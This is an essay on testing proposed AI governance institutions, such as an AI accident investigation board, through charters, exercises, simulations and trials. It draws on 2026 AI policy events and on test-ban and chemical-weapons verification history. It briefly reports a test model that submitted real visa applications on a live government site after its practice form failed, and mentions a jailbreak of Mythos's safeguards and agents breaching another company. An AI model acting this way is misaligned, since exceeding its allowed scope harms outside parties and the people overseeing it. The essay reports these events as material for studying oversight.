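# Prototyping institutions for powerful AI before a crisis

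## What an institutional prototype is

An institutional prototype is a working version of a proposed institution, limited in size, time or power, built to learn whether the design works. Engineers test a model of a bridge in a wind tunnel before they build the bridge. Designers of public bodies often skip this step, so faults appear only after a legislature has passed a statute and the agency has started work. Skipping it is riskier with powerful artificial intelligence (AI), which may require institutions that do not yet exist, such as bodies that test models before release, investigate accidents, oversee private auditors, or let the public decide contested questions.

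### Institutions, organisations and rules

Scholars use the word "institution" in wider and narrower senses. Hodgson (2019), in *Prospects for institutional research*, sees a consensus forming that institutions are systems of embedded social rules. This definition covers money, languages and etiquette as well as banks and states. Under it, an organisation is a special kind of institution with rules about who belongs to it and who is in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* focuses mainly on institutions that are organisations or systems of organisations. These consist of interlocking roles, each with its own tasks and rules, and a single rule or convention is only one part of such an institution.

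For AI governance, it is more useful to define an institution in something close to the narrower sense, as a lasting set of rules, roles and powers through which people make and carry out collective decisions. In accident reporting, for example, "Developers must report a serious incident within three days" is a rule, and an office with twelve staff that receives the reports is an organisation. The institution is the whole arrangement, which includes the duty to report, the investigators, their right to see records, the practice of publishing their findings and the expectation that developers will respond. It can span several organisations. An organisation can also outlast its institution, as when an office keeps its staff long after everyone has stopped listening to it.

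The encyclopedia entry also separates what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. Judges make up the US Supreme Court, but the court lasts because citizens accept its authority. Someone building a small-scale copy of a court can appoint judges in a week, but public acceptance is much harder to copy. So is institutional culture, meaning informal attitudes that appear in no charter, such as secrecy or unconditional loyalty to colleagues. The best reason to build a working version is that studying the rules, though much less work, would not reveal this acceptance or culture.

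### The three limits

Prototyping came into government from product design and computing. In *Prototyping and the New Spirit of Policymaking*, Kimbell and Bailey (2017) drew on their work with British civil servants and on definitions from those fields. One defines a prototype as a crude, incomplete working model that is quickly built. Another, from the design researcher Stappers, defines prototypes as "things we make to find out things". Stanford Law School applies the idea to rules, programmes and institutions, and places the prototype before the official pilot. A wider definition includes pilots, as long as the people running them intend to learn from them and can still change or drop the design.

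A prototype limited in size handles few cases, firms or people. A prototype limited in time closes on a date fixed in advance. A prototype limited in power can do less than the finished institution could, and may only give advice. A single limit is enough to make a prototype, though most have more than one.

The same limits that reduce the harm from mistakes also keep some problems from showing up. A board that hears three cases a year never has a backlog. A board that closes after six months gives an industry little reason to spend years cultivating its members, so it reveals almost nothing about capture, in which an institution comes to serve those it ought to check. A board that can only advise won't find out how hard a company would fight an order.

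An institution is a prototype only if somebody set it up to find out whether its design works. A tiny permanent agency or a temporary emergency committee does not qualify just because it is small or short-lived.

### One invented board, five forms of trial

A trial is any organised test of an institutional prototype. Trials differ so much in cost and realism that it helps to follow one example through all of them. Suppose a government is considering an AI accident investigation board modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes and recommends changes but does not punish anyone.

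The board is invented, but similar bodies have been proposed. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, lists an equivalent of the transportation board among institutions that might improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new federal investigative agency after a series of AI "breakouts", and DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) covers a proposal now before the US Congress. Such a body is needed because, as the research centre GovAI concludes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, present rules do not reliably lead to incidents being reported, let alone independently investigated.

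*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a suitable first case. The AI developer Anthropic was testing a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

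The easiest way to begin is with a written design. The designers draft a charter of a few pages, setting out who sits on the board, which events count as accidents, which records the board may demand and when it must publish. Then they check by hand how the draft would have applied to past events, which can reveal flaws. For example, GovAI recounts that when agents built by the AI developer OpenAI breached Hugging Face, another AI company, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A charter that used the same threshold would have kept the board out of the kind of case that made people want a board, and a careful reader could discover this in an afternoon.

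In an exercise, people play their roles in an invented emergency. Officials, company engineers, lawyers and a would-be chair spend a day working through a version of the visa case with added complications. The company's lawyer refuses to hand over the model's logs because they contain customers' data. The chair then discovers that the charter gives the board a right to the logs but names nobody who can rule on the objection. An exercise can expose gaps like this, but it covers only one case in a day, so it is a poor way to measure how often the board would get the right answer.

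Organisers can measure that with a simulation, in which they run the board's whole procedure many times in an artificial setting. They might build forty case files, each with realistic logs and a cause they planted, and give them to two teams of investigators who work separately under the charter's rules and deadlines. They then count how often each team found the planted cause and how often the teams agreed. Software agents can stand in for the companies and flood the board with reports, so that the organisers can see where it falls behind. Making the files takes far more work than a day of role-play, and the participants still have nothing to lose.

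In an advisory trial, the board investigates real incidents but has no power to compel anyone. Three developers might agree to let it investigate their incidents for a year, and it would publish findings that nobody has to follow. The engineers it interviews now have careers to protect. The government also learns whether it can hire investigators who understand the systems, which role-play can't show. The weakness is that companies must consent, so one with something to hide can stay out. Even when companies take part, the investigation may be too narrow. According to GovAI, the voluntary investigations of 2026 yielded concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

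A trial with legal force doesn't need the companies' consent. The legislature gives the board the power to demand records from every developer above a certain size for two years, with a sunset clause that ends the board on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Companies can challenge its demands in court, and the board can do them real damage by naming the wrong cause. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets selected firms operate under altered rules for a limited time, also belong in this category. No simpler prototype will show how a firm responds to an order it badly wants to avoid. But a design fault at this stage harms people or companies, so it is better to find beforehand any fault that an afternoon's reading could catch.

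This order is approximate, because a large simulation can cost more than a small advisory trial, and a bad result at any point may send the designers back to the charter. Trials also answer different kinds of questions. Kimbell and Bailey distinguish prototyping that checks a proposal against fixed requirements from more exploratory prototyping, which can change people's understanding of the problem. For example, the visa exercise might persuade all the participants that the country has enough investigators and lacks only an adequate duty to report. That result would be useful even though it would weaken the case for the board.

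### Two senses of "public"

People who ask for public trials may mean that the organisers should announce the trial beforehand, let outsiders watch, and publish the results, including the bad ones. Or they may mean that people whom the institution would affect should help to design it, sit on it or judge it.

An institution can easily have openness without participation, or the reverse. The accident board could stream every hearing and still consist entirely of engineers. It could also seat thirty citizens, drawn by lot, and meet in private because the logs reveal security flaws. Openness lets other people check the findings, while participation matters more for legitimacy, which means that those affected accept the institution's right to decide, though participation doesn't guarantee this. Kimbell and Bailey warn that design methods in government can absorb dissent and leave existing power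 stronger than before. That might happen here if critics of the AI industry spent a month in workshops on the layout of the board's reports and never got to discuss its powers.

### The events of June 2026

Most of this would also apply to a water board. A mismatch of speeds made it urgent for AI, and two events in one week of June 2026 showed that mismatch.

The first was *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 10 June. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act, and he worries that even the measures now under way are "at least a year out of step". He proposes regulating AI much as aircraft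 are regulated. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block the release of any that failed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

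Amodei acknowledges the case against hurrying. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might well have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has repeatedly seen this with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. Legislatures find it much harder than companies to rewrite their rules. Amodei does not go on to recommend prototypes, but they address the dilemma he describes. Lawmakers will probably get the details wrong if they act early enough to avoid being late, and prototypes let them make those mistakes at small scale first.

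He is also an interested party. Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that mandatory testing would burden Anthropic only slightly, since it already pays for such work, while raising costs for start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The proposal may still be a good one, but a trial of any such regime should look at who gains from it as well as whether it catches dangerous models.

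Two days after the essay, the government did block access to a company's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive on 12 June barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the directive was an export control from the Commerce Department. Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing the safeguards that keep Fable's users from accessing the powerful hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model.

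Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique was narrow, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

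The procedure was just as unclear. On 18 June, two members of Congress from each party put twelve questions to the Commerce Secretary in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evaluations lay behind the order, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction and who in the administration would decide. A testing body's charter would settle these matters at the outset. On one point, according to S&P Global's account of the July hearing, Kessler said that no review across government departments had taken place and that the law had not required one.

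*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) treats the episode as proof of a widening gap between what AI systems can do and the institutions that should govern them. That view has merit, but politics also played a part. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a quarrel over military contracts, and Kahn found observers who saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, a well-tested procedure might have changed little, because officials can often bypass a procedure when they want to.

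The factual half of the dispute is better suited to advance work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised in its announcement to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The company and the government had no shared severity scale on 12 June, when hundreds of millions of people were about to lose access to a model over one jailbreak.

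## Whether to try institutions out before they are needed

People who favour prototypes fear a repeat of June 2026 on a larger scale, with governments designing whole institutions in the middle of an emergency. Their argument has five premises:

1. Governments make large reforms in policy windows, which are short periods, often after a shock, when big changes become possible.
2. In a window, they adopt the designs that are ready.
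3. The first design for a new institution is usually wrong somewhere.
4. A trial finds some of the errors while they are still cheap to fix.
5. AI leaves less time than earlier technologies did to find the errors afterwards.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want to try an institution out early. But each premise can be more or less true. If windows of opportunity are rare, or if trials miss most errors, a trial may have some value but still not be worth running.

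### Shocks and ready-made designs

Some political scientists describe lawmaking as a "punctuated equilibrium", in which almost nothing changes for years and then a great deal changes at once. Watney applies this idea to AI. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the PATRIOT Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers, and to the Department of Homeland Security. Most of the US biosecurity system was created shortly after the anthrax attacks. Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the United States had created NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a national education funding programme. Watney thinks one or more such moments are likely for AI. The trigger might be a major cyberattack, a child safety crisis, a sudden leap by a Chinese laboratory, or something nobody can now predict.

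These examples are famous because so much changed. Watney does not count the shocks after which legislators did nothing, so we can't learn from his cases how often a shock leads to reform. Some reforms also pass without a shock. No AI catastrophe had forced California and New York to act, but Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *Radical Optionality* that both states have already passed laws requiring AI developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

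The premise fits Congress better. Winter and Bullock count only 27 of its bills that became law in 2023. Watney's example of a stalled reform concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. He estimates that a version able to carry out the Trump administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. He sees essentially no downside to it and blames the delay on inertia and low political salience.

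The time between a crisis and the government's response also varies. President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, but Congress took about fourteen months to create the Department of Homeland Security. Six weeks leaves time for little more than an exercise, while fourteen months would allow quite a lot of testing. The case for testing beforehand is therefore strongest for measures a government is likely to take in the first few weeks, such as blocking a model or seizing records.

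Watney wants "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" for governments to adopt, with the legal language and practical details already worked out. Without them, he expects panic, symbolic laws, rules written by industry, or whatever provisions are already available. This is plausible, and a tested design has a chance of adoption, but perhaps not a large one, because the people in power may dislike it or never have heard of it. Watney also warns that when an idea is too closely tied to one faction, the other side tends to define itself against it, and one administration then dismantles what the last one built.

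Institutions can be hard to change once governments adopt them. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are stickier than one might expect. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Future and Its Friends* that institutions become harder to reform or found as societies grow older and richer, because people have more to lose. If that is right, a mistake made during one policy window may last until the next.

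### Why first designs go wrong

Watney took his essay's title, and much of its outlook, from the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann wrote *Can We Survive Technology?*, about the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate control, in 1955, while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that banning dangerous technologies would not work because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and that the desire to abolish war might not last. The remaining option, he thought, was to make a long sequence of small, correct decisions. He also thought that new political forms would be necessary and that most "first guesses" would be wrong.

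Watney reads von Neumann's remark about wrong guesses as a warning about the new political forms, but in the original the guesses are about how technology will transform political and social relationships. Von Neumann then concludes that people should not take "presently proposed reforms too seriously", which is awkward for anyone preparing reforms in advance.

Von Neumann's remark still gives some support to the third premise. Any design for an institution relies on guesses about the society around it, such as who will build the powerful models, what they will want to hide and how much interference the public will accept. If most of those guesses are wrong, the design will probably be wrong too. But a trial today can check them only against today's society, and von Neumann was worried about a later one.

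Laws about technology provide more direct evidence, and Winter and Bullock discuss three that ran into trouble:

- The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.
- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.
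- The European Union's AI Act attaches certain duties to each model, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

A trial would probably have missed the problem with the California bill. Winter and Bullock say that the $100 million threshold made sense in the summer of 2024, so a trial held that summer would have gone well. A trial of the audio law would probably have missed its problem too, because it would have used the recorders available at the time. The European difficulty existed from the start. If the drafters had given ten officials the files on twenty modified models and asked which were new, the officials would probably have disagreed.

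A trial can show where a design fails under present conditions, but it is a poor way to discover that a forecast is wrong. To deal with bad forecasts, Winter and Bullock suggest letting a regulator update definitions instead of setting them in statute. They acknowledge the drawback that regulators answer less directly to voters than legislators do.

### What a small experiment can teach

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for small experiments in government in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and reality in society*, which the blogger leontrolski reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). Popper contrasts the "Utopian" engineer, who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with the "piecemeal" engineer, who draws up plans for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts. He argues that if a plan for one institution goes wrong, the damage is limited and the plan is fairly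 easy to correct. He compares this to developing an engine. Even with a blueprint from the greatest expert, a manufacturer first makes a model and adjusts it bit by bit.

Popper's second reason was that when a reform changes many institutions together, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains this point and also describes what he called the "human factor". People make their own choices inside an institution, so even a careful design will behave in ways its designers did not foresee, which is one more reason to build a working version.

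Popper's argument supports some kinds of trial more than others. He agrees with the Utopians that an experiment with socialism in an isolated village would be of little value, because we want to know how things work under normal social conditions. His own examples, which include a new tax and a new kind of life insurance, take place in ordinary society. By this standard, a day of role-play for the accident investigation board is rather like the village experiment, since the participants have nothing to lose. A year of voluntary investigations at real companies is closer to the insurance example. If officials treat success in the role-play as proof that the board works, they will become more confident in it without much more reason to be.

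The piecemeal engineer also works on evils that already exist, and Popper points out that the people who suffer from them can judge for themselves. Their complaints show whether the reform is helping. An accident board could learn this way because AI accidents are already happening. A body meant to respond when nobody can shut down a powerful AI system would have no real cases to learn from, so its designers would have to invent them. Popper's argument therefore supports a trial of the accident board much more strongly than a trial of the emergency body.

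*A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) adds to the case for experiment by showing how places could learn from comparing their results. Its model comes from manufacturing firms that survey rival products and methods, let separate teams propose changes to a provisional design, and trace each breakdown to its cause. In the version for government, Congress would authorise and pay for experiments by states and other local bodies. In return, these bodies would publicly declare their goals, propose measures of progress, and refine the measures as they compared results. Each place could then copy what worked elsewhere and learn early that a promising idea would not work. *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, a later paper by Sabel and Simon, describes the same bargain, in which local units get broad discretion and the central government measures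 how they perform.

Declaring goals in advance is useful even for a single trial, because organisers then have a harder time redefining success later. Popper worried that powerful interests would become invested in the success of a grand Utopian experiment. A small trial can have the same problem, since its founder wants it to grow and its funder wants good results.

Comparison is harder to arrange. Dorf and Sabel admit that the local council at the base of their scheme exists nowhere in full, though they find pieces of it in areas such as policing and military procurement. Comparison also requires places that do things differently. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes American states as laboratories that have developed and tested ideas for AI safety law, and asks Congress to adopt the results nationwide. But the company praises the laws of California, New York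 and Illinois because they share requirements. OpenAI's evidence is that legislatures agree, but they could agree on something that doesn't work, and comparing three states with nearly the same rules can't show which of two approaches is better.

Watney has a suggestion closer to what Dorf and Sabel had in mind. A government could charter two or three organisations with the same mission but different theories of how to achieve it, much as DARPA funds rival technical approaches to one problem.

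### The pace of AI

Countries can often repair an institution they first got wrong, as they did with nuclear weapons. Watney notes that governments had about a quarter of a century to assemble the treaties, inspectors and hotlines of the nuclear era. They were sometimes too lax and sometimes too strict. They took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, and they made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation. The world also needed luck, since on at least two occasions, in Watney's telling, avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgment of a single Soviet officer.

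He expects AI to leave much less time. Researchers at the leading companies tell him there is a realistic chance that AI systems will begin improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop within 12 to 24 months. Winter and Bullock add that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

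But the same speed makes it harder to learn beforehand. A two-year trial of the accident board would report at the end of the period those researchers have in mind, and its findings would concern models that hardly anyone still used. This is a serious objection to any trial of technical content, because a list of dangerous capabilities or a threshold for reporting may be out of date before the organisers have written up their results.

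The speed at which AI models change is a weaker objection to testing procedures, such as who can demand a company's logs, who rules when the company refuses, and whether engineers will speak frankly to an investigator who cannot punish them. These questions depend mostly on people and law, which change more slowly than models do. Designers who are short of time should test the procedures first, within weeks where possible, and expect to replace the technical parts.

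The crisis may also differ from the one people rehearsed. A government could spend a year preparing for an AI-assisted cyberattack and then face a scandal about children and chatbots. Some of the preparation would carry over. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies cannot coordinate in an emergency unless they already have a working system for sharing sensitive information. Such a system would help in almost any crisis. Other lessons could do harm in the wrong setting. An accident board that has learned to spend six months on an investigation may be a bad model for a body that must decide overnight.

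### Whether existing agencies would do

A sceptic might accept these arguments and still see no need for new institutions. An existing agency has staff, a legal basis and working relationships with companies, while a new one may spend its first years recruiting. Even NASA, the best-known agency created in response to Sputnik, took over the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics agency.

OpenAI wants to turn an existing office, CAISI, into a very different institution in stages, because it says AI will create challenges that "existing institutions are not equipped to address". Congress would first make CAISI permanent and fund it properly, then add duties one at a time, each with the staff and powers to carry it out. Once the office was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release.

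The company has a stake in the details of its plan. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, whereas Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty, so understaffing would make compulsory testing optional in practice. The government could check in advance whether the planned staff is large enough by having them run thirty evaluations and counting how many finish on time.

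Enlarging an existing agency therefore doesn't remove the need for a trial, though it may change who should host one. A prototype can run inside an existing office. Watney also raises the possibility of building a technical body outside government, where it can move faster, and bringing it into the bureaucracy later. A government could test which approach works better.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock share much of this reasoning but recommend a different approach, which they call radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They base this on four assumptions: AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; a technology with such large military uses will need some government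 oversight; and the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

Their measures include reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and faster hiring, perhaps with a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They would also have Congress wait to override state AI laws until it has decided on a federal approach. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) presents the strategy as compatible with several others, including private regulators and stricter liability for developers.

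Supporters of prototypes can agree with most of this. Both approaches involve starting before the crisis, being wary of detailed forecasts and trying to keep mistakes reversible. But radical optionality mainly gives a government people and information, while a trial gives it knowledge about a design. A government could follow all of Winter and Bullock's advice, employ two hundred excellent engineers, receive full reports from every developer, and still not know whether an accident board needs the power to compel evidence. It needs both approaches, since a well-tested charter is not much use without engineers. If money is short, the engineers should probably come first, because they would be useful under almost any design.

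There is some disagreement over how much burden to place on AI companies. Winter and Bullock want measures that impose almost none. Written designs, exercises and simulations meet that standard, but a two-year trial with legal force may not. They do say, however, that they would wholeheartedly support a well-scoped scheme for independent verifiers, as long as a competent public office supervised them. These verifiers would be private bodies, licensed or recognised by the government, that check whether developers meet set safety outcomes.

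They also consider the worry that regulators who are given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that the powers to gather information and hire experts are not easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the rest. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. This reply is weaker for prototypes, because a trial may involve using the very powers that raise the worry. Once a tribunal has judges, staff and a record of decisions, officials will find it easier to use, including when they shouldn't. A sunset clause helps if lawmakers let the tribunal expire.

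Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on keeping options open. They say so much is at stake that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting the money and a 5% chance of some benefit would justify its cost a thousand times over. Whether the same reasoning holds for trials of institutions is worth checking.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has a 0.5 chance of facing a crisis in which it needs a certain institution. The present design has a 0.3 chance of working, and a trial would raise that to 0.5 by exposing faults that the designers could fix. If the crisis comes, the government has a 0.2 chance of adopting the tested design. Otherwise it adopts something else, which has the same 0.3 chance of working as the untested design.

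Without the trial, the government has a 30% chance of getting a working institution in the crisis. With the trial, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 34%. The gain is four percentage points, and since the crisis has only an even chance of happening, the expected gain is two. The same answer comes from multiplying three numbers:

chance of crisis × chance of adoption × gain from the trial = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

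A trial is therefore worth up to 2% of what a working institution would save. If the institution would save $10 billion, the trial is worth up to $200 million, more than two years of the budget Watney suggests for CAISI.

False confidence reduces the value of the trial. Suppose officials trust the tested institution and drop other precautions, so that if it fails, the extra damage equals a fifth of what a working institution would have prevented. The tested design still fails half the time, so the expected extra damage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, which halves the trial's value. The table gives the result for other inputs.

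| Case | Chance of crisis | Chance of working, before and after trial | Chance of adoption | Value of trial | Value after false confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% | 1% |
| Crisis less likely | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Adoption less likely | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Trial teaches little | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.5% | −0.8% |
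| All three of these | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.025% | −0.04% |
| Adoption more likely | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Optimistic throughout | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% | 8.8% |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate pessimism about all of them cuts the estimated value of the trial by a factor of eighty, even before allowing for false confidence. With $10 billion at stake, the trial would then be worth $2.5 million, which would pay for many exercises but probably not for a two-year programme with its own investigators.

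The sum also leaves out some benefits. An accident board would investigate ordinary incidents even if no crisis came, and its staff would gain experience. The designers might also learn early that they should abandon the idea. For an institution with plenty of everyday work, these benefits could easily be larger than the 2%.

The negative figures matter more than the small ones. Winter and Bullock's case for almost unlimited spending works when the worst outcome is wasted money, but they also warn governments against counterproductive measures, and a trial can be one. In the starting case, if there is an even chance that the crisis differs too much from the rehearsal for the trial's lessons to apply, the tested design's chance of working averages 0.4. The benefit then falls to 1%, less than the 1.2% lost to false confidence, and the country would have done slightly better without the trial.

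In the starting case, the trial stops being worthwhile once false confidence adds damage equal to 40% of what a working institution would save. The limit is about 8% for the trial that teaches little. Neither limit depends on how likely the crisis is or how likely the government is to adopt the design, because both change the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. So if organisers learned little from a trial and officials came away too confident, persuading the government to adopt the design will increase the expected damage.

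## What earlier trials and rehearsals achieved

A trial is worth running only if it improves a design and somebody then uses the improvement. Governments have tested institutions before, both deliberately and by accident. The results range from a worldwide monitoring network that still operates to a pandemic exercise whose warnings led to little action.

### A seismic network before the test ban

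The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. A state that wants to cheat will probably test underground, where ground shaking may be the only signal that escapes. Detecting the test means picking out one small bomb from thousands of earthquakes and quarry blasts. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 designed a network of about 170 control posts to do this, but nobody built it. More expert meetings followed until 1973. Two Swedish researchers then concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system, and in 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts.

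The group spent twenty years designing and testing a network, although for most of that time nobody was negotiating a treaty. Its first trials were small and mainly checked whether countries could send each other readings at all. Three global tests followed, which Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian institute where they worked.

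For two months in the autumn of 1984, 75 seismic stations in 37 countries sent basic readings, such as the time and strength of each tremor, to three data centres over the weather services' telex network. The trial mainly showed that equipment and standards needed more work.

The second test, in 1991, was harder. Many stations now also sent recordings of the ground motion, and four centres (in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area) each analysed the data, then tried to agree on a single list of events. Having several centres presumably appealed to governments that did not want a rival to control the analysis. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) covers 42 days of data from 60 stations in 34 countries. The stations reported 65,000 signals, of which about a fifth arrived after the deadline and more than half could not be matched to any event. Only about 40%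 of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four centres.

The design made it predictable that four centres would sometimes disagree, but it took a test to show how often they would and how much work it took to reconcile them. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that one major conclusion was that a single centre would be better.

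The third test therefore had one centre, in Arlington, Virginia, which had about 50 staff and cost the United States roughly $30 million a year. It began full operation in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and ran for five years. North and Stead report that the centre published a list of seismic events for every day except during one week in May 1995, when its database failed. In a side experiment, two teams analysed the same data separately. Their lists differed mainly over events near the limit of what the network could detect, which is where a government testing in secret would try to stay.

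In *Monitoring a CTBT*, Ringdal (1996) drew lessons from the first year that apply well beyond seismology. Recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than expected, and often depended on money or technical help from another country. Organisers had to plan the evaluation before they built the system. It also helped to have evaluators who understood the system but did not run it. Stations were unevenly spread, so many of the conclusions came from a few well-covered regions.

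The treaty's negotiators kept much of the test's design, including the single data centre and the division into primary and auxiliary stations. Most of the 50 primary stations on their list were already taking part in the test. The United States later gave the centre's software to the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. A successful trial made adoption easier but wasn't required. The negotiators left out satellites, partly because of the price, and several other methods that nobody had tested widely. But they included networks for detecting radioactive material, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, although countries had shared little experience of those methods either.

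Politics helped too. North and Stead say that rapid political change after the second test removed long-standing objections to sharing continuous data in real time. Ringdal and colleagues say the 1994 to 1996 negotiations exploited a window of political opportunity. This is probably the best historical example of a tested design being ready when the opportunity came. The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

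The treaty itself is still not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and Ringdal and colleagues counted eight missing in 2021. Russia withdrew its ratification two years later. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China all refuse to ratify, and that the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume testing. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can carry out the on-site inspections that were supposed to settle doubtful cases.

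Designers sometimes keep a fault because they want the feature that causes it. No seismic test could have revealed this problem, but the negotiators could see on paper that their rule let any of 44 countries block the treaty. They chose the rule because many of them thought a ban without all the nuclear powers would be worth little.

### Practice inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or undeclared, in another member's territory. During the negotiations, governments liked the idea of inspecting their rivals but feared that foreign inspectors would see military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the late 1980s Britain began holding practice challenge inspections at its own military sites, and several countries ran trial inspections at chemical factories.

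The British trials examined how much a host could hide while still convincing inspectors that it had no chemical weapons. John Walker, a British official, summarised the lessons at a workshop described in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). One was that inspectors could have some form of access to even the most secret building if the host prepared carefully. The convention contains a version of this idea called "managed access", under which a host may cover equipment or log off computers but must make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns. Another lesson, which would have been hard to learn from the draft treaty alone, was that inspectors grew suspicious and felt led around when hosts were too helpful.

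The trials were too small to reveal some other problems. Tucker lists eight countries that had run them by 2002, some with the convention's own inspectorate taking part, and says that all used teams of roughly ten people. A large military or industrial site might need many more. The workshop's organisers invented a case that required 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew to the country each day had only ten free seats per flight. The earlier trials had never run into this difficulty because a team of ten could travel together on one plane.

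When Tucker wrote, five years after the convention took effect, no government had requested a real challenge inspection, even though the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention. Two decades later there had still not been one. Tucker says the likely reasons include the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the other side would demand an inspection in return. So the trials improved the treaty's text, but they did not show whether any government would be willing to request an inspection.

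### A carbon market with too many permits

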